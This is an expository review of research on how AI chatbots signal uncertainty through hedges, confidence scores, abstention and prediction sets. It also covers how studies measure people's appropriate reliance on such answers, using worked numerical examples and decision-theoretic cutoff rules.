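# Hedged, probabilistic and partial answers from AI, and how far people rely on them

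## The ways an AI can respond to doubt, and how reliance is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. They also carry an imperfect signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the ways of reading that signal into three groups: looking up the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced, asking the model how certain it is, and asking it the same question several times to see whether the answers agree.

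The developer decides how much of that signal users see. The model can answer without showing any doubt. It can decline to answer because it may be wrong, which researchers call *abstention*. Or it can give a *graded answer*, which includes some indication of how doubtful the answer is. A form of answer is useful to the extent that it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*. Accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*.

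### One doubtful answer in six forms

Suppose a person describes a round, scaly, itchy patch on the forearm and asks a chatbot what it is. The model's best answer is ringworm, a fungal infection, but eczema can look much the same. Based on the model's confidence signal, ringworm has about a 60% chance of being right. The developer could present this in at least six ways.

| Form | What the person reads |
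|---|---|
| Plain answer | "This is ringworm, a fungal infection. An antifungal cream usually clears ringworm." |
| Abstention | "I can't tell reliably from a description what this patch is." |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but this may be ringworm, a fungal infection. An antifungal cream usually clears ringworm." |
| Percentage | The plain answer, followed by "Confidence: 60%" |
| Set of options | "This is ringworm, discoid eczema or psoriasis." |
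| Marked passage | The plain answer, with the words "This is ringworm" highlighted as doubtful |

Of these, the marked passage shows most specifically where the doubt lies. Antifungal cream does clear most ringworm, but it is uncertain whether this patch is ringworm, and someone who reads "60%" under the whole answer has to guess which statement the figure refers to. The set of options lists alternatives to compare with the patch but doesn't pick one. Statisticians call such a list a *prediction set* if it is designed to contain the right answer at a stated rate, such as nine times in ten over many questions. Abstention keeps some people from treating eczema as ringworm, but it also withholds an answer that would be right six times in ten, so a graded answer can be more useful.

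Experimenters use similar forms. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models open their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Villavicencio and colleagues showed the same medical answers to four groups of people. One group saw no sign of doubt, another saw a single score with a red bar for the whole answer, a third saw the doubtful words shaded, and the fourth saw a diagram with a separate score for each step of the reasoning.

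Abstention is easy to confuse with refusal, since in both cases the person gets no answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish them by the reason for not answering. A model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, because the evidence is missing, the problem has no solution, or the question rests on a false premise. It refuses when an answer would be unsafe, even if it could have given a good one. For example, a chatbot is abstaining if it declines to name the patch on the forearm, but refusing if it declines to explain how to poison a relative. Only abstention gives the person information about how reliable the answer would have been. Some datasets combine the two. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of real chatbot conversations, label any declined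 request a "refusal", whatever the reason.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score has good *calibration* if the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so that six in ten of the answers marked 60% are correct. It has good *discrimination* if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a score can have good calibration without good discrimination. Their extreme example is a model that gives every answer a score of 0.6.

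Take ten medical answers, six right and four wrong, and two models that score them.

Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and six in ten are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Model B assigns 90% confidence to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one. Its average confidence is 86% when only 60% of its answers are right, so it is badly overconfident, and a person who takes "80%" at face value will accept all four wrong answers. Yet its discrimination is perfect, since anyone who learned the pattern could use a cutoff of 85% to accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Relabelling Model B's scores would therefore correct its overconfidence. Model A gives every answer the same score, so relabelling could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

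Steyvers and colleagues use the standard measures of calibration and discrimination. For calibration, they sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. This *expected calibration error* is 0 for Model A and 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.38 for Model B. For discrimination, they use the area under the curve (AUC or AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties conventionally count as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For Model B, the right answer scores higher in all 24, so the AUROC is 1. For Model A, all 24 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from random scores. Real models fall in between. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic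 factual questions and found AUROC values mostly from 0.70 to 0.85.

The same measure can be applied to people's judgments. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a model's answer with its usual explanation and asked for the probability that the answer was right. The internal probabilities of the three models, all of them now old, reached AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants, who read only the text, reached about 0.59 to 0.60. The text left out much of the information about likely errors that the models' probabilities contained. Longer explanations made participants more confident in right and wrong answers alike, without making them any better at telling the two apart.

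### The advice experiment

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, follow earlier work on automation in treating *reliance* as a behaviour and *trust* as an attitude. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general and reject one particular recommendation.

In the usual experiment on reliance, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence, or a longer version of it, in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The first answer matters because it shows what the person would have done without the AI. If someone already thinks a skin patch is ringworm and the AI agrees, their final answer of "ringworm" is no evidence that the AI influenced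 them.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore set aside the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, and build two measures from the conflicts that remain:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person stays with the first answer.

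RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to follow the AI's advice would score 1 on each. A low RAIR means underreliance and a low RSR means overreliance.

In their own trial, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with a small payment for each correct decision. The AI's accuracy was 86%, but the researchers chose 16 reviews per person so that it was right on only half of them, to get enough wrong advice to study. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it. RAIR was 30% with the verdict alone and 39% with the highlights, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 72% with the verdict alone and 69% with the highlights, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

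Participants mostly kept their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. They switched to wrong advice in 28% of the relevant cases, which gives the RSR of 72%, and to right advice in only 30%. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that participants could tell when the advice was wrong, which seems too generous. With highlights, the two switching rates were 31% and 39%, so participants got better at distinguishing right from wrong advice, though they had barely done so without highlights, and RSR alone would not have shown this.

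The three-step design does not suit every question. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used medical questions meant to be ones laypeople could not answer unaided, so a first answer would have been mostly a guess. The researchers instead showed the AI's answer straight away and counted how often people's own answers agreed with it. They acknowledge that some people might have given the same answer without seeing the AI's. The groups can still be compared, because chance agreement should be about equal in each.

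Records of real use are far larger than any experiment, but they lack known right answers. Biswas and Lin collected 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user's next message questioned or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on, and the transcript does not show whether the accepted answer was right or whether the user had checked it elsewhere. Experiments with known right answers are therefore hard to replace for studying appropriate reliance.

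### General caution and better discrimination

A hedge can reduce overreliance by making people warier of every answer, right or wrong, or by making them warier mainly of the wrong ones. Suppose a person's first answer conflicts with the AI's advice in 200 cases, with the AI right in 100 of them and the person right in the other 100. The columns below compare plain answers with two possible effects of a hedge.

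| | Plain answers | General caution | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 100) | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 100) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| RAIR | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| RSR | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| All switches (of 200) | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct final answers (of 200) | 120 | 120 | 140 |

Under general caution, people accept 20 fewer wrong answers but also 20 fewer right ones, so they end up correct as often as before. A study that measured only overreliance would report this as a success. Under better discrimination, people accept 30 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones.

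*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes this distinction using signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out a signal from noise. It treats a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. Discrimination, *d′*, is the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after converting each to a position *z* on the bell curve: *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms). Bias, *c*, is minus half the sum of the same two positions, and a positive value means a general tendency to reject advice. In the example, bias goes from −0.3 for plain answers to +0.3 in both hedged columns, so the two hedges make people equally reluctant to take advice. *d′* is 0.5 for plain answers, still 0.5 under general caution, and 1.1 under better discrimination, so only the last makes people better at telling right advice from wrong.

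General caution can raise or lower accuracy, because real conflicts rarely split evenly between those where the AI is right and those where the person is. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. With that mix, 1,000 cases would contain 340 conflicts. At the switching rates in the table, people would resolve 212 of them correctly with plain answers, 196 under general caution and 230 under better discrimination. A hedge that lowers all acceptance evenly therefore does harm where the AI is right in most conflicts and helps where the person is usually right, even though the person has learned nothing about which answers to doubt.

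It also matters how readily people accept advice to begin with. In the pooled data, when people's answers conflicted with the advice, they adopted the advice in only 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where theirs was right. They were already reluctant to take advice, and more reluctance would mostly have led them to reject good advice. But these figures come from tasks on which people had their own view. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug may have no first answer, and may start out far more accepting.

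The effect of hedging depends partly on which answers the model hedges. Yona and colleagues note that a model that hedges every answer equally gives no signal about any particular one. Uniform hedging can still make people more careful, and some may then check the answers themselves, but it cannot direct them to the errors.

Studies of AI explanations show that a general shift in acceptance does occur in practice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations built around examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations built around the features of the case, meaning they took more good advice. They also had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation, meaning they took more bad advice. The comparison groups differ and the estimates are imprecise (the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1 to 25 points), but the two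 measures moved in opposite directions, as expected if people were accepting more advice in general.

### What trust ratings and agreement rates leave out

In the table, people switch to the AI's answer 80 times in 200 under general caution and just as often under better discrimination. A researcher who counted only switches, or only final agreement with the AI, would therefore find the two hedges identical.

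In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, people agreed with the AI more often when they saw the doubtful words shaded, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. The AI was wrong on four of the eight questions, so accuracy would have stayed the same if agreement rose equally on right and wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of the questions may explain the lack of improvement, which is also possible. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the overall agreement rate.

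A score that combines responses to right and wrong advice can mislead, even when it is called "appropriate reliance". If right advice is more common than wrong advice, any general increase in acceptance will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the trials were split by whether the AI was right, there was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

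Trust ratings measure reliance less directly than agreement rates, since they do not record what people did. In the hotel review trial, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 with the bare verdict and 4.40 with the highlights, while the share of right advice that people adopted differed by nine percentage points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would only have given the same information as the agreement rate, which does not show whether the advice people followed was right.

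This limits what some of the largest studies can show. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various confidence and source indicators, and asked how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed. The results help show how people perceive an indicator, but not whether it would lead anyone to reject a wrong answer.

Studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance often measure only half of it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. If a study measures only overreliance, general caution toward the AI will always count as an improvement, because the correct answers that people reject are left out.

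## What a graded answer can add to abstention

Someone who reads an AI's answer can follow it or do what they would have done without it, such as rely on their own judgment. If all errors are equally bad, the better choice is the one more likely to be right. When the chatbot identifies a skin patch as ringworm with 60% confidence, a pharmacist who would identify 80% of such patches correctly should keep their own answer if the two differ, but a parent who would guess right 30% of the time should take the chatbot's. If the chatbot abstained, the pharmacist would lose nothing, but the parent would lose a useful answer.

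### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of *c*. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so answering is better than abstaining when *p* is above 1 − *c*. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the cutoff is 80%. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, add that *c* should be below 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, because a coin toss has an average penalty of 0.5 and would be better than abstaining at any higher *c*.

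The value of *c* depends on what the person does once the AI has abstained. Someone who then answers alone, and is right with probability *q*, will be wrong with probability 1 − *q*. That is the expected loss from abstaining, so the cutoff is *q*, and the AI should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the person. The cutoff would be 80% for the pharmacist and 30% for the parent, or lower for the parent if finding another answer takes time or money.

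A single cutoff also hides differences among the answers that pass it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *c* at 0.2, it is enough to know that *p* is above 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This spares developers from estimating exact probabilities. But a specialist who is right 90% of the time should accept the answer at 96% and overrule the one at 88%, and can't tell them apart if both appear without probabilities.

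### One hundred answers and three readers

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 50 are 95% likely to be right, 30 are 70% likely and 20 are 40% likely. Its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. The table shows how many correct final answers each of three readers can expect. For now, each reader's own accuracy is the same on every question, and the reader knows what it is.

| | Reader right 30% of the time alone | Reader right 60% alone | Reader right 80% alone |
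|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Always follows the AI | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| AI abstains below 60% | 74.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| AI abstains below 80% | 62.5 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| AI shows its confidence, and the reader follows answers that beat their own accuracy | 76.5 | 80.5 | 87.5 |

The reader who is right 60% of the time on their own gets 47.5 + 21 + 8 = 76.5 questions right by always following the AI. If the AI abstains below 80% confidence, this reader gets the same 47.5 from the questions it answers and 30 from the 50 it leaves to them, for a total of 77.5. If the AI gives confidence scores instead, they can also follow its 70% answers and replace only the 40% ones with their own, which gives 47.5 + 21 + 12 = 80.5.

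The 80% cutoff is ideal for the 80% reader, who gains nothing from also seeing the scores. The 30% reader loses 14 correct answers under that cutoff, because even the AI's worst answers are better than that reader's guesses. If the three readers are equally common, they average 81.5 correct answers with the scores and 79.8 with the best single cutoff (60%). This advantage comes from the differences between readers, so a tool for equally skilled specialists could abstain at the right cutoff and do just as well.

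Developers often choose a cutoff without assigning a penalty to abstention. They may instead cap the error rate among the answers shown, or require the system to answer a minimum share of questions. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best system under either goal still uses a single cutoff and decides at random whether to answer cases exactly at it. With a 10% cap on errors, the AI in the example would show all 50 of its best answers and 12 or 13 of the 30 at 70%, chosen at random regardless of which ones readers needed.

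### When readers don't use the scores as intended

The 60% reader's gain over abstention depends on following the 70% answers and rejecting the 40% ones. If this reader ignores every answer below 80%, the total is 77.5, the same as if the AI had abstained. If they follow every answer, the total is 76.5, worse than abstention. If they follow a share *f* of the 70% answers and a share *g* of the 40% answers, the total is 77.5 + 3*f* − 4*g*, because each 70% answer they follow adds 0.1 correct answers on average and each 40% answer they follow subtracts 0.2. With *f* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.6, the total is again 77.5.

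Suppose the AI opens all 50 of its doubtful answers with "I'm not sure, but". Unless something else in the answers helps the reader separate the two groups, *f* and *g* will be equal, and the total can't rise above 77.5, because only 58% of the hedged answers are right, slightly fewer than this reader would get alone. The 30% reader can follow all of them and get 14 more right than with abstention. A single level of hedging can therefore help people who know little about a subject without helping those who know more.

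Ideally, when the AI abstains, people do as well as they would have done with no AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) note in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that most earlier work assumed this. If abstention lowered the 60% reader's accuracy to 55%, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the question was hopeless, the abstaining system would lead to 75.0 correct answers, fewer than always following the AI. Abstention could also make people try harder, and experiments are needed to find out which happens.

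Even if abstention doesn't change how people behave, it leaves them with the hardest questions. Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people whether wildlife photos contained an animal, using only photos on which an AI had been unsure. Without seeing the AI's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photos that the AI classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Suppose the reader with 60% accuracy shows a similar pattern, and is right on 70% of the questions where the AI is most confident, 55% of the middle group and 42.5% of the group where it is least confident. Their overall accuracy is still 60%, but they get only half of the withheld questions right. The abstaining system then leads to 72.5 correct answers, compared with 76.5 for always following the AI and 77.0 for following it only when its confidence is above 60%. A developer who set the cutoff from people's average accuracy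 would make the AI abstain too often.

### Miscalibrated scores

Scores that rank answers correctly but run too high do more harm when the AI shows them to readers than when it uses them to decide which answers to withhold. For withholding, the developer can find a good cutoff by trying several on past cases with known answers. Suppose the AI in the example labels its three groups 99%, 90% and 70% when the true rates are still 95%, 70% and 40%. The 60% reader would then follow every answer and get 76.5 right. A developer who had tested the cutoff could withhold the last two groups, and the same reader would get 77.5 right.

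A single cutoff can also fail if the scores are more reliable for some kinds of question than for others. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes such a case in a model called Laya, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Correcting the scores and then applying one cutoff reduced the average penalty by up to 0.028 per item compared with one cutoff on the original scores, equivalent to 28 fewer errors in every 1,000 items. Keeping the original scores but using a separate cutoff for each group of items reduced it just as much. Either method therefore works equally well for a system that only abstains, but only correcting the scores helps readers who will see them.

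### Letting readers choose the cutoff

An abstaining system can use a different cutoff for each reader. If each reader in the example could set the cutoff to their own accuracy, and the system applied it correctly, the results would match the last row of the table.

When models decide whether to abstain, they seem to apply a confidence cutoff that no reader chose. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer every question, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The model's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second, as if it had an internal threshold. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 13.4% wrongly.

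*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models, most of them from 2025, barely abstained more often as the announced penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points. A right answer earned one point and abstaining earned none, so with a penalty of λ points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). That cutoff is 80% for a penalty of 4 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The researchers then applied the correct cutoff to the confidence each model had stated. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Never answering would have scored 0, so the model's stated confidence was useful but still too high.

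Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to abstain when its confidence was below a requested level. Raising that level from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions it answered by only about two percentage points. A separately trained component, which scored each answer and withheld those below the requested level, worked better. It let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own confidence let through answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. But on a second set of questions, the trained component scored worse than a system that always abstained. Personal cutoffs therefore look feasible on questions like those used to calibrate the system, but much less dependable on others.

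### When one error costs more than another

So far every error has cost the same. A doctor deciding whether to treat a possible infection faces two different errors: treating a healthy patient (a false alarm) and leaving a sick one untreated (a miss). If the probability of disease is *p*, treating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and not treating has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Treatment is the better choice when

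*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for treatment is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the doctor should treat many patients who probably don't have the disease.

If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor should treat every patient whose probability of disease is above 10%. An AI that names the likelier diagnosis, and abstains unless it is 80% sure, will report "no disease" for every patient below 20%, including some the doctor should treat. Among 100 patients at 15%, treating nobody means 15 misses, which do as much harm as 135 false alarms, while treating everybody means 85 false alarms. Among 100 patients at 5%, treating nobody does as much harm as 45 false alarms, while treating everybody causes 95. If the AI's cutoff were raised to 95%, it would abstain for every patient between 5% and 95%,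 and the doctor couldn't tell a patient at 6%, who should go untreated, from one at 60%. Displaying the probability of disease would let the doctor decide correctly in all of these cases, provided it was well calibrated near 10%.

Developers could build the 10% cutoff into the system if they knew the costs, but these vary with the patient and the treatment. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes replacing the costs with a limit on how often the system may abstain. That gives the developer a workable rule, but the doctor still doesn't learn which side of 10% a patient is on.

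### A benchmark for reliance

Even people who use a confidence score perfectly will accept some wrong answers. The 60% reader who follows the AI when its confidence is above 60% accepts 80 answers, of which 11.5 on average are wrong. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, all 11.5 count against the reader, even though the reader had no way to tell which answers were wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people's decisions with the best decisions the available information allows. Their *baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. Their *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who picks the better of the two in each case. For the 60% reader, the baseline is 76.5, and the benchmark is 80.5 if the confidence score is the only information.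 The difference of 4 is the most that combining the person and the AI can add.

They then divide a real person's shortfall into two parts, using a constrained ideal: a decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the person did, but in the best cases. *Reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained ideal, and comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* is the gap between the constrained ideal and the person's actual score, and comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The table applies this to the 60% reader. For simplicity, it includes all the answers the reader follows, whereas Guo and colleagues count only those on which the person and the AI disagree.

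| What the reader does | Answers followed | Correct | Best possible for that number followed | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows answers above 60% | 80 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores all answers below 80% | 50 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Follows everything | 100 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Follows the 95% answers and a random half of each other group | 75 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

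The last reader follows almost the right number of answers, so urging more or less trust in the AI would recover at most half a correct answer. This reader needs help telling the 70% answers from the 40% ones. The split between following the wrong number of answers and following the wrong ones resembles the split between bias and *d′* in signal detection theory, but it is measured in lost score, so choosing wrongly between two nearly equal options adds little to the loss.

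Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. People did over-rely on it, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from poor discrimination. The size of that loss is uncertain because the main analysis treated the experiment's data as the whole truth, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knew which answers had turned out to be right. A more cautious estimate, which grouped similar cases together, supported the same conclusions.

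The benchmark can also show that participants in an experiment had little to gain from choosing when to follow the AI. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker would have scored only slightly higher than someone who always followed it. However the AI presented its advice, participants scored lower than they would have by always following it. Telling them the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, and the reliance loss was similar.

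The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the case and the AI's prediction together. Predicting first brought their overall use of the AI closer to the ideal but did not help them recognise when it was likely to be wrong.

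## Whether models hedge on the answers they get wrong

A model can give a confidence score with every answer, but it usually hedges only some of them. The value of these hedges depends on *targeting*, the extent to which they appear on wrong answers rather than right ones. If a model hedged all its wrong answers and no others, readers could reject every error without losing a right answer. The same number of hedges placed at random would not help readers tell which answers to doubt.

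### Sources of a confidence signal

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens it chose are the easiest confidence signal to obtain, but they can be far too high. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked puzzle pieces by following a person's instructions. It gave its choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. Flattening the probabilities, with a setting fitted to cases with known answers, lowered the average to 53% but did not make the signal better at separating right choices from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.62 afterwards).

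Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, collected extra answers and had a second model check whether each one contradicted a given sentence in the original answer. If 5 of 20 extra answers contradict a sentence, its confidence is 75%. This method works without access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes more computation and misses errors that the model repeats in every answer.

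Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the question) as input. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other. On factual questions, the probes became informative very early in the network. But in 9 of 11 such tests, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that stage, so the early signal may mostly reflect which kinds of question are hard.

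The last source is the model's own stated confidence. This works with any chatbot, but the result depends heavily on the format. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, with one of five labels. The two ratings barely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.13), and about 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher. But when the same models could pass on a question, and gained one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, they passed on 27% of the questions where they had rated their confidence at 90 or more.

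The researchers had recalibrated versions of all three signals for 842 questions. On these, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, at 0.037, compared with 0.050 for probes and 0.070 for agreement among samples. But it was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones, and agreement among samples was about twice as good by their measure. The calibration error for stated confidence was low because it stayed close to 28%, the share of answers that were right.

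Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests a possible reason why stated confidence is a poor guide to errors. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered questions and stated their confidence, then later chose whether to give a fictitious user the answer or reply "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by a median AUROC difference of 0.13 for verbal labels and 0.20 for numbers. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, and predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. The mismatch also appeared in four reasoning models. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect how likely a model is to give its answer, which is related to whether the answer is right but not the same.

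### Turning a signal into words

A model may hedge unprompted or because it was instructed to. A program outside the model can also add a fixed phrase whenever a confidence score falls below a cutoff, or pass the score to a language model to put into words. The language model's wording can lose information even when the score is accurate.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4, put the output of a simulated forecasting system into words. The models had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but the phrases did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities, so a model might use "likely" for one forecast and "unlikely" for another with a higher probability. The models did even worse at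 describing how certain the forecast itself was, and giving them the exact figures did not solve the problem. The scoring also penalised models for leaving phrases unused, which may explain part of the poor result.

A model's hedges could still be informative if it used them consistently. Liu and Cohan tested this in 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence from the agreement among its sampled answers, then calculated the average confidence for each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, a phrase's average was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from a different dataset. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12. "I think" from GPT-5 can therefore mean quite different levels of confidence in different subjects.

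The phrases kept a fairly stable order from one dataset to another, but much of this stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, and it also fell clearly for most other models. For most of these models, readers can learn more from whether a sentence has a hedge than from which hedge it has.

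### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted how often five open-weight models hedged without being asked to. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron.

The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Those rates give hedging an AUROC of 0.57 as a yes-or-no signal of error (one half plus half the difference between the rates). The researchers' three-level measure, which also separated assertive from neutral wording, had an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would catch only about a quarter of the errors.

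Models' confidence signals are often good enough to target hedges better than this. Yona and colleagues found signals with AUROCs in a range that comfortably includes 0.75. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, hedging based on a signal with that AUROC could cover about 68% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing. For example, they asked which tribe "this chief" belonged to without naming Geronimo. The models asked for the detail or declined to answer 34% of the time, and guessed the rest of the time. The error rate among their answers rose from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers that were hedged rose only from 22% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 6% of the guesses began by stating an assumption or noting that something was missing. The models might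 hedge more in ordinary use, because the instructions asked for accurate and concise answers and the researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting.

There is less evidence on stronger models. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older open model Llama 3.3 70B on 1,365 questions about MRI physics and scanners. Without multiple-choice options, the three commercial models got about 60% right. Hedging words such as "maybe" and "possibly" predicted wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model. This was a secondary analysis in a single technical subject, and another language model graded the answers. Models released since then may hedge differently.

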